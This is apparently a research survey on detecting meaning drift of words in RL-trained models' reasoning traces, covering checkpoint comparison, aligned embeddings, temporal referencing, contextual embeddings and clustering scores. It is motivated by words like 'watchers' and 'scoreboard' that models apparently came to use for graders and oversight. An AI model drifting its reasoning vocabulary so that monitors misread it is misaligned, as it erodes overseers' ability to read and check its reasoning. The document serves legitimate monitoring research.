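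The checkpoint with fewer uses of a word limits the comparison. For OpenAI's four words, that was the early checkpoint. If a word appears there 0.005 times per 1,000 tokens, collecting 300 uses takes 60 million tokens, or 20,000 traces. It may take less compute to sample heavily at only two checkpoints, or to choose problems that bring the word up more often, provided both checkpoints get the same problems.

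### What to compare each checkpoint with

A change score needs a reference text, and different references answer different questions.

Comparing each checkpoint with the model RL started from shows how far a word's meaning has shifted since RL began. That starting model has sometimes already had further training after pretraining. OLMo-3 Think went through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training (which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones) before RL, so Kou and colleagues compared its RL checkpoints with the preference-trained model. Comparing them with the pretrained base would have mixed the effects of all three stages.

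Comparing each checkpoint with the previous one shows when a word's vector moved, but it can miss gradual change. If the vector turns 10 degrees in the same direction between each checkpoint and the next, the cosine distance for each interval is 1 − cos 10°, or about 0.015, which could easily pass for noise. After nine intervals, the vector has turned 90 degrees and its distance from the start is 1. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would miss a word that changes and then changes back, but the intermediate checkpoints would show it. Kou and colleagues' RL-Zero checkpoints are between 100 and 500 training steps apart, so a larger score over a longer gap doesn't mean that the word changed faster.

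Human-written solutions are a third reference, used to test whether an outside reader would misunderstand the word. Sullivan and Koller use this reference in their definition of drift. They compare it with a measure of forgetting by Shenfeld and colleagues, which uses the starting model as its reference. The two measures can give different results. If a base model already used a word oddly and RL didn't change that usage, its distance from the base is zero, but a human reader would still be misled.

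Many words will differ between traces and human text simply because published solutions are tidy and a trace is closer to someone thinking aloud. Sullivan and Koller allow for a human reference specific to one task, such as mathematical reasoning, and human solutions to the same problems would come closest to this. Researchers could also measure each word's distance from human text at both the first and the last checkpoint. Only an increase in distance would point to RL, since an equal distance at both checkpoints is probably due to the style of traces or to earlier training.

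The starting model is the best main reference for a detector that should catch words like "watchers". Its reasoning text has the same style as the later checkpoints' and covers the same problems, so no human corpus is needed. Comparing against the previous checkpoint can then help date any change the detector finds.

### Which words to score

The simplest choice is a fixed list of words. Kou and colleagues used one containing "wait" and related forms such as "hmm", "hold on" and "actually". A fixed list allows close study of each word, but it misses words that nobody would suspect before reading the traces, such as "scoreboard" in o3's reasoning.

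Scoring every word above a minimum count avoids having to guess in advance which words changed. With 6 million tokens per checkpoint, a minimum of 100 uses keeps every word that appears at least about 0.017 times per 1,000 tokens. The minimum has to apply at both checkpoints, since an average over three early uses is mostly chance. But this rule also excludes words that were rare at first and later became common, as OpenAI's four words did. A larger early sample brings some of them above the minimum, and the rest can go on a separate list for someone to read by hand.

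A third option is to score only words that the starting model already uses, at any frequency. This suits tests of whether ordinary words have changed meaning. It leaves out words that appear only in later checkpoints, since they have no earlier meaning to compare. If people use such a word in similar problems, human-written text can stand in for the missing early uses.

A reasonable first pass is to score all words with enough uses at both checkpoints, plus a short fixed list of words related to grading and oversight. Choosing the minimum number of uses and the list before seeing the scores keeps researchers from adjusting them to favour an interesting word.

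### Public checkpoint series

The most useful public source is OLMo-3. In *Olmo 3* (2025), its developers describe releasing training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development. Kou and colleagues sampled these checkpoints:

| Series | Training | Checkpoints sampled |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero Math | RL directly from the base | base, 100, 200, 400, 700, 1000, 1400, 1900, final |
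| OLMo-3 7B Think | RL after supervised and preference training | start, 25, 100, 250, 500, 750, 1000, 1375 |
| OLMo-3 7B Think-SFT | Supervised training only | 5,000, 15,000, 25,000, 35,000, 43,000 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B Think | RL after supervised and preference training | start, 100, 300, 700, 1200, 1800, 2300 |

The supervised run is a useful control. It starts from the same base model as RL-Zero, so a word that changes in both runs probably didn't change because of RL. Step numbers aren't comparable between supervised training and RL.

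The repositories may hold more checkpoints than these. Ai2 gives a short script that lists every stored version of the 7B Think model, with names such as "step_1375". Kou and colleagues could determine only that the final RL-Zero checkpoint came after step 1900. It is probably from step 2000, because the upload note in Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math* repository reads "step 2000". Developers can replace the files behind a model's name, so it is safer to record the exact version used. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) does this with a snapshot hash, a code that identifies one version of the files.

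Ai2 has also released RL-Zero runs for code, instruction following, general chat and a mixture of domains, and its *olmo 3 post training* collection mentions intermediate checkpoints for each domain. These could show whether a word's meaning changes only when the model trains on a particular kind of task. The upload note for *Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code* reads "step 3000", so that run seems to be longer than the mathematics one. The code and mathematics runs both have newer 3.1 versions, but the card for *Olmo 3.1 7B RL Zero Math* names the mathematics dataset in one place and the coding dataset in another, so the correct dataset needs to be confirmed before that run is used.

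Other groups have added to the OLMo-3 series or started their own:

- AIML-TUDA trained the 7B Think model for 1,850 more RL steps on the same data. The group also trained a sibling model for the same number of steps with logic problems added. The card describes final models, not intermediate checkpoints.
- cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* repeats the first 100 steps of the 32B supervised run, with checkpoints every 25 steps. Its purpose is to trace when the model starts to mention being evaluated, which makes it a natural place to look for words like "watchers".
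- *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* offers 20 checkpoints from a rerun of the 7B supervised training, closely spaced at the start.
- *BODHI* (2026) comes with intermediate checkpoints of models trained on mathematics and mazes, including Qwen3-8B before and after RL.

The reasoning-cues project has also published traces from the OLMo-3 base and RL-Zero models. However, Kou and colleagues describe the project as inserting chosen opening words into traces, and text produced that way isn't a fair sample of what a model writes without them.

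There are fewer models to choose from outside language-only models. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) surveyed RL-trained models that reason about images and found that only a few had enough released checkpoints to study training stage by stage.

### When a developer releases neither traces nor checkpoints

*BODHI* notes that the popular vendors don't release intermediate checkpoints from this part of training. Without them, outsiders can't compare how a word is used before and after RL, so they can't tell when its meaning changed or whether RL was responsible. If the traces are also hidden, outsiders can't study the word at all. A summary of the trace written by another model doesn't help much, because it may replace the words being studied.

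With only the final model's traces, outsiders can compare its usage with human text and find words that look odd, but they can't tell whether the oddness came from RL, earlier fine-tuning or the pretraining data. For example, the weights of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b are public but its base model isn't, so Kou and colleagues could include it only as an endpoint.

Comparing successive products, such as o3 and a GPT-5 model, is a poor substitute for comparing checkpoints from one training run, because the products may differ in their base model, data and tokeniser. Training a small stand-in model can show that a training method changes word meanings. But meanings drift in different directions in separate runs, so the stand-in cannot show what a word means in a particular vendor's model.

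The developer could run the comparison itself and publish the results. A table of flagged words, with their counts and change scores at each checkpoint, would reveal far less than the weights or the full traces. OpenAI published something close to this for its four words. Outsiders would still have to trust the developer's choice of problems and settings, so the developer should publish those too.

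## Comparing one vector per word: aligned embeddings

The simplest way to measure how much a word's meaning has changed between two checkpoints is to learn one static embedding for the word from each checkpoint's traces and compute the distance between the two. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky described the standard method in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change* (2016), using two centuries of books. The main difficulty is that separately trained embeddings aren't directly comparable.

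### From a corpus to a vector

Researchers build the vectors either by counting or by prediction. To count, they move a window through the text, for example four words on each side of the current word, and record every pair of a word $w$ and a context word $c$. Raw counts mostly reflect how common each word is, so they convert them to positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI):

$$\mathrm{PPMI}(w,c)=\max\left\{\log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}-\alpha,\;0\right\}$$

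Here $p(w,c)$ is the pair's share of all recorded pairs, $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are the shares containing each word, and $\alpha$ is a constant that removes weak associations. Suppose a sample yields a million pairs, of which 1,000 are for "watchers" and 2,000 have "score" as the context word. The two words would be paired about twice by chance. If they are paired 40 times, the ratio is 20 and its logarithm is 3.0. Hamilton and colleagues set $\alpha$ to log 5, or about 1.6, which leaves an entry of 1.4. A word such as "the", which appears near "watchers" about as often as expected by chance, gets an entry of 0. The vector for "watchers" has one entry for each context word, so it can be tens of thousands of numbers long.

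Skip-gram with negative sampling (SGNS), the method behind the word2vec software, learns much shorter vectors, often of 300 numbers. It gives each word a word vector $v_w$ and a context vector $v_c$, which start out random. For each pair in the text, training increases the product $v_w \cdot v_c$. It then draws a few context words at random and decreases their products with $v_w$. Over the whole corpus, it maximises

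$$\sum_{(w,c)\in D}\log\sigma(v_w\cdot v_c)+\sum_{(w,c)\in D'}\log\sigma(-v_w\cdot v_c)$$

where $D$ is the set of observed pairs, $D'$ is the set of random ones, and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar word vectors, because training pulls them towards the same context vectors. Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues (2019), in *A Wind of Change*, note that SGNS and PPMI are closely related: the products that SGNS learns approximate the same association values, shifted by a constant.

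The SGNS objective depends only on dot products between word vectors and context vectors. Rotating all the vectors together leaves those products unchanged, so their orientation depends on the random starting values, not the text. Two runs on identical text could therefore give "watchers" vectors at right angles, a cosine distance of 1. PPMI doesn't have this problem because each column represents the same context word, such as "score", at both checkpoints.

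### Finding the best rotation

Orthogonal Procrustes alignment removes the arbitrary turn. Put the vectors of the same $n$ words into two matrices, $A$ for the early checkpoint and $B$ for the late one, with one row per word. The task is to find the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings the rows of $A$ as close as possible to the rows of $B$:

$$\min_R \lVert AR-B\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad R'R=I$$

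The prime swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and the double bars with the square stand for the sum of the squared entries. The condition $R'R=I$ allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve every length and angle within $A$. Alignment therefore can't alter how the early checkpoint's words relate to one another. Multiplying out gives

$$\lVert AR-B\rVert^2=\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert B\rVert^2-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R'A'B)$$

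where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on $R$, so the best $R$ makes $\mathrm{tr}(R'A'B)$ as large as possible.

A standard routine, the singular value decomposition, writes $A'B$ as $USV'$. Here $U$ and $V$ are rotations or reflections, and $S$ has non-negative numbers $s_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{tr}(R'USV')=\mathrm{tr}(S\,V'R'U)=\sum_i s_i z_{ii},\qquad Z=V'R'U$$

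$Z$ is also a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes $Z$ the identity matrix and gives $R=UV'$.

Before fitting, researchers usually scale each vector to length 1 and subtract the average vector from each matrix. Hamilton and colleagues did not subtract the average.

This two-dimensional example of the calculation also omits the subtraction. Suppose "test", "crowd" and "digit" keep their meanings, but the late space happens to be rotated by 90 degrees relative to the early one. "Watchers" starts in the same direction as "crowd". It rotates with the rest of the space, but also moves 53 degrees towards "test" because its meaning changes.

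| Word | Early vector | Late vector | Raw cosine | Early vector after alignment | Cosine after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| test | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| crowd | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| digit | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| watchers | (0, 1) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 | (−1, 0) | 0.6 |

The raw cosines are misleading. The three stable words appear to have changed completely, and "watchers", the only word that did change, appears to have changed least.

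Fitting the rotation on the three stable words gives

$$A'B=\begin{pmatrix}0.48&1.36\\-1.64&-0.48\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.8\\-0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\-0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

$$R=UV'=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This $R$ is a quarter turn that takes $(x, y)$ to $(-y, x)$. The stable words now match exactly. "Watchers" has a cosine of 0.6, so its distance is 0.4, all of which comes from the change in its meaning.

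### When the anchors move too

The words used to fit the rotation are called anchors. The example used anchors known to be stable, but with real text nobody knows in advance which words are stable, so people usually fit the rotation on every word the two corpora share. *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (Gonen, Jawahar and colleagues, 2021) calls this objective self-contradicting, because it tries to bring each word's two vectors together, even for the words whose changed usage the method is meant to detect.

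Adding "watchers" to the anchors in the example changes the fitted turn from 90 to 77 degrees. The distance for "watchers" falls from 0.40 to 0.24, and each stable word gets a false distance of 0.02. If three more words move in the same way as "watchers", the changed words outnumber the stable ones four to three. The best turn is then 59 degrees, which gives the stable words a distance of 0.14 and the changed words 0.08. Ranking the words by distance would put the three that kept their meanings at the top.

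*Fake it Till You Make it* (Gruppi, Adalı and Chen, 2021) gives a real example of this problem. It compares American English from 1810–1860 with text from recent decades. Between the two periods, "bit" gained its computing sense, while "bag" did not change. With every shared word as an anchor, the distances were 0.40 for "bit" and 0.41 for "bag". With selected anchors, they were 0.61 for "bit" and 0.01 for "bag".

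Gruppi and colleagues select anchors by creating artificial changes. They shift some word vectors towards those of unrelated words, train a small classifier to tell the shifted words from the current anchors, and apply it to the whole vocabulary. They then take the words it labels stable as the new anchors, refit the rotation, and repeat.

A few changed words among tens of thousands of anchors would barely affect the rotation. Many words shifting in the same direction would affect it more, and RL could plausibly cause this. OpenAI's four words all came to refer more often to things outside the story, and other words for games or audiences may have done the same. Reasoning traces about mathematics may also have a small vocabulary, so each changed word would have a larger effect on the rotation.

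Terms that the problems define, such as "triangle" or "divisor", seem to be safe anchors for reasoning traces, but a 300-dimensional space needs about 300 anchors pointing in varied directions. Fewer would leave part of the rotation undetermined. Anchors drawn only from mathematics may also align words about people poorly.

Researchers can check the alignment on words they expect to be stable. *QMUL-SDS @ DIACR-Ita* (2020) measures the cosine similarity of stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". *Dynamics of Meaning* (2026), a study of six centuries of Sinhala, reports the error that remains after alignment. It aligns every century with the thirteenth, and each checkpoint could similarly be aligned with the starting model. Leaving some likely anchors out of the fit and checking whether they still match would be a fairer test than measuring the error on the anchors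 used in the fit.

### The recipe on historical text

Hamilton and colleagues trained separate vectors for each decade, aligned successive decades, and ranked words by the cosine distance between their vectors. They also tested a third kind of vector, which uses a singular value decomposition to compress the PPMI table into 300 columns. (The paper is also known for two proposed laws relating a word's frequency and number of senses to its rate of change, which a later section discusses.)

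For English fiction, they inspected the ten words that each method ranked as most changed between the 1900s and the 1990s. They judged seven of the ten SGNS words to be real changes, compared with four for the compressed table and one for PPMI. One of the seven was "wanting", which had mostly meant "lacking" and came to express desire. PPMI's list included "know", "got" and "would", whose contexts had changed because fiction was written in a different style. RL also changes the style of traces, so PPMI would probably flag many conversational words in them.

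SGNS lost its advantage when trained on less text. On a corpus of 410 million words, it showed a statistically significant trend for only half of the known shifts tested, compared with 89% on the full Google Books data. The compressed table did better on the smaller corpus, but it was the most sensitive to quirks in the collected texts, such as advertisements printed in novels.

Even the smaller corpus averages about 20 million words per decade over 20 decades, more than three times the 6 million tokens in the earlier example of a checkpoint sample. The method's success on books is therefore weak evidence that it would work on one batch of traces.

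### Starting from the earlier vectors

Vector initialisation trains the late vectors starting from the early ones instead of from random numbers, so the two spaces are already aligned and need no rotation. Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues credit the idea to Kim and colleagues in 2014. Further training should barely move a word's vector unless the word appears in new contexts.

However, the distance also depends on how much training the word receives. If "watchers" took on a new meaning but appeared only ten times in the late text, its vector would stay close to its old position and the word would look stable. A common word's vector gets many more updates, and each can move it a little. Hamilton and colleagues warn that this may bias the method towards finding change in frequent words. OpenAI's four words became more frequent, so some of the distance measured with vector initialisation could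 come from that increase rather than from a change in meaning.

With several checkpoints, it seems safer to initialise each checkpoint's vectors from the starting model, because initialising them from the previous checkpoint would give the last checkpoint's vectors far more training than the first's. Even so, rare words make this method a poor choice for the main detector.

### One joint corpus with tagged targets

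Temporal referencing combines the texts and trains once. Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, describe the procedure, which works as follows for two checkpoints:

1. Combine both checkpoints' traces into one corpus.
2. Extract the pairs of words and context words, as for ordinary SGNS.
3. When "watchers" is the word whose vector is being learned, tag it as "watchers-early" or "watchers-late".
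4. When "watchers" is a context word for another word, leave it untagged.
5. Train one set of vectors and compare the two tagged versions directly.

Both versions of "watchers" are trained with the same context vectors for "crowd" and "score", so they share one space. Because context words are never tagged, researchers can tag every candidate word in the same run.

To compare noise, Dubossarsky and colleagues used American English from the 1920s to the 1970s and a shuffled version of the same text. Shuffling spreads any real change evenly across the decades, so the distances that remain are noise. They subtracted the average distance in the shuffled text from the average in the original:

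| | Separate training | Temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|
| SGNS | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| PPMI | 0.028 | 0.033 |

A larger difference means more of the measured distance reflects real change. PPMI needs no rotation, so its small gain must come from sharing context words between decades. SGNS gained about five times as much, probably because temporal referencing also removed the alignment step. In tests with planted changes, most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms on stable words, which matters when a person has to inspect every flagged word.

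Sharing context words could also reduce the amount of text needed. If researchers pool all nine RL-Zero checkpoints at 6 million tokens each, they can train the context vectors on 54 million tokens. Each tagged version of a rare target word would still be trained only on its own uses, but against more stable context vectors. Dubossarsky and colleagues expected temporal referencing to need less text, but left tests on very small corpora for future work.

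Temporal referencing assumes that context words keep their meanings. Giving every checkpoint the same problems makes this assumption more plausible for traces than for historical text, at least for words that come from the problems. The assumption is less plausible for words about grading. If "reward" and "watchers" changed together, the single context vector for "reward" would blend its early and late uses. "Watchers" might then look stable because it still appeared near "reward".

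### Comparing neighbours instead of coordinates

Gonen and colleagues avoid alignment by asking which words are closest to the target in each space. Let $NN_1^k(w)$ be the $k$ nearest neighbours of word $w$ at the early checkpoint and $NN_2^k(w)$ its $k$ nearest at the late one. The score is

$$\mathrm{score}^k(w)=-\left|NN_1^k(w)\cap NN_2^k(w)\right|$$

so a word that shares fewer neighbours across the two spaces ranks as more changed. Rotation doesn't affect the result, because it leaves every angle within a space unchanged. In the two-dimensional example, the nearest neighbour of "watchers" is "crowd" in the early space and "test" in the late one, which shows the change without any alignment.

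The neighbour lists also help a reader see how a word's use changed. When Gonen and colleagues compared tweets by younger and older celebrities, "dam" ranked among the ten most changed words. Its neighbours in the older group's tweets included "river" and "reservoir", while those in the younger group's included "damm" and "huh", because the younger group used it as an exclamation.

Ranking by neighbours also gave more stable lists than alignment when they retrained the vectors with a different random seed. Many of the words that alignment ranked highest were people's names. The gain in stability was substantial with about 250 neighbours or more, and they recommend using 1,000.

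A list of 1,000 neighbours is too long for a small vocabulary. Two random lists of that length share about 25 words if 40,000 words are eligible, but about 333 if only 3,000 are. Gonen and colleagues suggest changing $k$ to suit the vocabulary, but a shorter list is somewhat less stable. Their smallest corpus had 42 million words, seven times the checkpoint sample.

Another problem is that scores can understate a change that several words share. For example, "watchers", "scoreboard" and "reward" may remain one another's neighbours if they all shift towards grading. Gonen and colleagues count this insensitivity as an advantage because it keeps names from dominating the ranking, but in traces it could hide the shift researchers are looking for, particularly if $k$ is small.

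### Using static vectors on reasoning traces

All these tests used human writing, so applying their results to reasoning traces requires some inference. The closest historical comparison in size is the English part of Schlechtweg and colleagues' 2020 competition, whose two corpora had 6.5 and 6.7 million tokens. The competition's leading systems all used static vectors and handled alignment in different ways, so corpora of this size can support the approach. But the best systems ranked the English words much less accurately than the German words, for which there was about ten times as much text. The corpora also differed in other ways, so size may not be the only reason.

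Aligned embeddings can detect changes in meaning even when one corpus covers a narrow subject. In *A Wind of Change*, Schlechtweg, Hätty and colleagues compared general German text with about a million words about cooking. *Form* changes from "shape" in the general text to "baking tin" in the cooking text. Gonen and colleagues later found that both alignment and neighbour comparison ranked 21 such words by how much their meaning changed, much as human judges did. But the general corpus was about a hundred times larger than the cooking corpus, and differences like the one in *Form* are easy to detect. A word's early and late uses in reasoning traces may be much closer in meaning.

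Repetition in looping traces is probably a more serious problem. Gonen and colleagues removed duplicate tweets because heavily repeated spam distorted the vectors. It would help to remove repeated passages from traces before training the vectors, and to limit how many uses of a word can come from one trace.

Every method here is limited when the target word is rare. With a context window of four words on each side, 30 uses of "watchers" supply at most 240 context words, and many of those will be words like "the". Gonen and colleagues scored only words with at least 200 uses, and Hamilton and colleagues required 100 per decade in their smaller corpus, so a word with 30 uses would miss both cutoffs. For such words, collecting more traces is likely to help more than changing the method.

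Static vectors have one clear advantage over contextual embeddings: they can be learned entirely from the traces, without outside information about what a word ordinarily means. If the late checkpoint always uses "watchers" near words about tests and scores, the word's vector will reflect only that use. An encoder pretrained on human text might place those uses closer to the ordinary meaning. Schlechtweg and colleagues suggest that such outside information contributed to the weaker results of contextual systems in their competition. They also found that word frequency affected static vectors more strongly, so a high change score for a word that became much more common needs careful checking.

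Temporal referencing looks like the best first choice, because it avoids the rotation and makes the most of a small sample. Neighbour lists could then help a reader judge the highest-ranked words. Training several times with different random seeds and keeping only the words that score high every time would remove some accidental results, but not words that changed only in topic. *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (Goworek and Dubossarsky, 2026) cites recent work in which many of the high scorers in full-vocabulary searches were such words.

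Static vectors also tend to miss a new meaning that is still uncommon, because they blend all of a word's uses. For example, suppose the old use points in the direction (0, 1) and the new one in the direction (1, 0). If half the late uses are new, their average is (0.5, 0.5), at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the old direction. If only 5% are new, the average is (0.05, 0.95), at a distance of about 0.001, which would be too small to distinguish from noise. Goworek and Dubossarsky describe how the field has increasingly moved to giving each use its own vector.

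## Comparing individual uses: contextual embeddings and clustering

Contextual embeddings give each use of a word its own vector, so a new meaning found in only 5% of the word's uses at the later checkpoint shows up as a small group of vectors instead of being lost in an average. Each checkpoint then has its own set of vectors for the word, and there are several ways to measure how far apart the two sets are.

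### From a use to a vector

Most work of this kind follows the pipeline that Giulianelli and colleagues set out for historical text. For two checkpoints, the steps are:

1. Find the uses of the target word in each checkpoint's traces and draw the same number from each.
2. Cut out a window of text around each use.
3. Run each window through the encoder, which computes a vector for every token in it.
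4. Keep the vector at the target word's position.
5. Compare the early set of vectors with the late set.

Giulianelli and colleagues used BERT, a language model trained on books and Wikipedia to use the text on both sides of a removed word to predict it. Its smaller version represents each token with 768 numbers at each of 12 layers.

Measuring change in a common word doesn't require embedding every use. Cassotti, Siciliani and colleagues (2023), in *XL-LEXEME*, drew 200 sentences per period, scored them, and averaged the scores over ten such draws. The variation between draws also gives some idea of how much a score depends on which uses were picked.

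Giulianelli and colleagues used windows of 128 tokens. A wide window is useful for traces because what "watchers" refers to may depend on something the model wrote several sentences earlier. But it also takes in more of the topic, and neighbouring windows begin to overlap. Kou and colleagues found 36 uses of "wait" in a solution from the final RL-Zero checkpoint, one every 77 tokens, so windows of 128 tokens would share much of their text. The base model's solution to the same problem had one every 216 tokens, so most of its windows would not overlap. The uses from the final checkpoint would therefore look more alike than they are. Scoring words with both a short and a long window would show whether a result depends on this choice.

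The encoder may split a rare word into pieces, such as "watch" and "ers". Researchers usually average the pieces' vectors, as Periti and Tahmasebi (2024) did in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*. Spelling and punctuation also affect the vectors. When "wait" lost its comma during RL, that alone probably changed its vectors. To study only meaning, researchers could lowercase the text from both checkpoints and remove any punctuation directly after the target word.

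Each layer gives a different vector for the same use. Giulianelli and colleagues summed the vectors from all layers. Periti and Tahmasebi tested each layer separately and found that layers 8 to 10 usually worked better than the last. They also tried every combination of two, three or four layers. Some of these did better still, but none was best across languages and models. With 781 combinations, a few will score well by chance, so it is safer to pick one middle layer, such as the eighth, before looking at any scores.

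### Keeping the encoder fixed

The checkpoints are language models, so each could encode its own traces, but the resulting vectors would reflect changes in the weights as well as changes in word use. Training alters the weights that turn text into vectors, so two checkpoints can give the same sentence different vectors. The distance between their vectors for "watchers" would be above zero even if the model used the word exactly as before.

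Kutuzov and Giulianelli (2020), in *UiO-UvA at SemEval-2020 Task 1*, tested a close equivalent with ELMo, an older language model. They trained a model on the earlier historical corpus, trained it further on the later corpus, and used each version to encode the text from its own period. They then ranked words by how much their average vectors differed between the periods. The ranking's correlation with human judgments, averaged over four languages, was 0.114, compared with 0.370 for a single ELMo model trained on both corpora and used for both periods.

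The problem may be smaller for some kinds of RL. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) tracked embedding drift during training and found that embeddings barely moved in OLMo-2-Instruct during post-training, although they moved considerably in the other models studied. That result may not hold for a long zero-RL run. Using one encoder for everything is an easy way to avoid the problem altogether.

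That one encoder could be a checkpoint, such as the starting model, as long as it also encodes the text from all the others. A checkpoint has the advantage of having been trained on this kind of writing. However, models that generate text from left to right compute a word's vector without using the text after it. In "the watchers will score this answer", the vector for "watchers" would leave out the useful evidence, "will score this answer".

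Another way to make an encoder familiar with traces is to fine-tune it on traces pooled from every checkpoint, then freeze it. Kutuzov and Giulianelli did this with historical text, and BERT's average correlation rose from 0.278 to 0.373.

### Distance between averages, and average distance

Call the early vectors $A$ and the late vectors $B$, and let $d$ be the cosine distance. Prototype distance (PRT) averages each set and compares the two averages:

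$$\mathrm{PRT}(A,B)=d(\mu_A,\mu_B),\qquad \mu_A=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}a$$

Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every early use with every late use and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{APD}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}d(a,b)$$

Suppose a model's traces use "score" to mean either the result of a match or the grade for an answer. In a simplified space, every use in the match sense has the vector (1, 0) and every use in the grade sense has (0, 1). In the base model's traces, 90% of uses have the match sense and 10% have the grade sense. At a later checkpoint, the shares are 40% and 60%.

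The averages are then (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), which gives

$$\mathrm{PRT}=1-\frac{0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6}{\sqrt{0.82}\,\sqrt{0.52}}=1-\frac{0.42}{0.653}\approx0.36$$

For APD, two uses are at distance 0 if they share a sense and 1 if they don't. An early use and a late use picked at random differ in sense with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, so APD is 0.58.

Now suppose each sense has a 50% share at both checkpoints. The word's usage hasn't changed, and PRT is 0. But half of all pairs still differ in sense, so APD is 0.5, almost as high as for the word that changed. Ranking words by raw APD would put any word with several stable senses near the top. Mathematical traces contain many such words, including "root" and "degree".

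When every vector has length 1, APD equals $1-\mu_A\cdot\mu_B$, while PRT also divides the dot product by the lengths of the two averages. Vectors that point in many directions partly cancel out, so their average is short. The two measures differ because PRT's division corrects for this shortening, which APD leaves in. With vectors of length 1, APD can also be computed from the two averages without going through every pair.

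APD therefore needs a baseline. A natural one is the average distance between uses from the same checkpoint:

$$\mathrm{APD}(A,B)-\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{APD}(A,A)+\mathrm{APD}(B,B)\big]$$

For the word that changed, the distances within checkpoints are 0.18 and 0.48, so the corrected score is 0.58 − 0.33 = 0.25. For the stable word it is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. With real samples, the averages within a checkpoint should leave out each use's distance to itself, which is always zero and would make the baseline too low.

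Real encoders seldom put two senses at right angles. If the two senses of "score" were only 0.2 apart, the same change in shares would give an APD of 0.12 and a PRT of 0.05. APD and PRT values from different encoders are therefore not comparable. PRT values also aren't comparable between papers that define it differently. Kutuzov and Giulianelli define it as 1 divided by the cosine similarity, so a word that hasn't changed gets 1, and "score" would get about 1.55 if its senses were at right angles.

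### Clustering both checkpoints together

The third measure sorts the uses into clusters, then checks whether each cluster's share has changed. It's important to pool the uses from both checkpoints before clustering, because otherwise researchers would have to work out which early cluster corresponds to which late one. With pooled uses, the clusters are the same at both checkpoints, so researchers can calculate the shares by counting each cluster's uses at each checkpoint.

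Let $p$ and $q$ be the lists of shares at the two checkpoints. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q)=H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when all uses fall in one cluster and highest when they are spread evenly. JSD is 0 for identical shares and 1 bit when the checkpoints have no cluster in common. For "score", the averaged shares are 0.65 and 0.35, with an entropy of 0.934 bits. The entropies at the two checkpoints are 0.469 and 0.971, which average 0.720, so JSD is 0.934 − 0.720, or about 0.21 bits. Its square root is the Jensen-Shannon distance, the measure used earlier for "cell", which is 0.46 for "score".

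Giulianelli and colleagues' paper and Kutuzov and Giulianelli's both misprint the formula, with a minus sign between $H(p)$ and $H(q)$. As printed, it gives 1 for the stable 50/50 word and about 1.19 for "score". Periti and Tahmasebi print an equivalent formula correctly.

JSD doesn't depend on how far apart the clusters are. If the senses of "score" were only 0.2 apart, JSD would still be 0.21, provided the clustering separated them. This helps when an encoder places different senses close together, but it also means that a shift between two nearly identical uses counts as much as a shift between unrelated ones.

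### How many clusters

The two usual ways to form clusters are k-means and affinity propagation, according to *A Survey on Contextualised Semantic Shift Detection* (2023). K-means needs the number of clusters, $K$, in advance. It starts with $K$ centres, assigns each use to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its uses, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. Giulianelli and colleagues ran it for every $K$ from 2 to 10 and kept the $K$ with the highest silhouette score, which is high when uses are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster.

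The silhouette score is undefined for a single cluster, so this procedure splits every word into at least two groups, even a word with one steady use. *Historical Ink* had the same problem with nineteenth-century Spanish, where many target words probably needed only one cluster.

Affinity propagation picks some of the uses as examples and groups each remaining use with the example it fits best. The number of clusters therefore comes from the data, and it can be one. But *Russian word sense induction by clustering averaged word embeddings* (2018) notes that two settings strongly affect this number: the preference (how readily a use becomes an example) and the damping (how slowly the algorithm revises its provisional answer). To keep the number steady, *Historical Ink* (2024) sets the damping at 0.975, a value chosen by inspecting the results by hand.

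Affinity propagation often finds far more clusters than a word has senses. In *Capturing Evolution in Word Usage* (2020), it produced 160 clusters per word on average, many with only one or two uses. Its change scores still agreed better with human ratings than those from k-means with a few clusters. The paper's explanation is that finding a word's senses and detecting change are different tasks, and that small differences in usage help with the second.

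For traces, using too few clusters can hide a change in a word's meaning. If both senses of "score" fall into one cluster, that cluster contains 100% of the word's uses at both checkpoints, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0.

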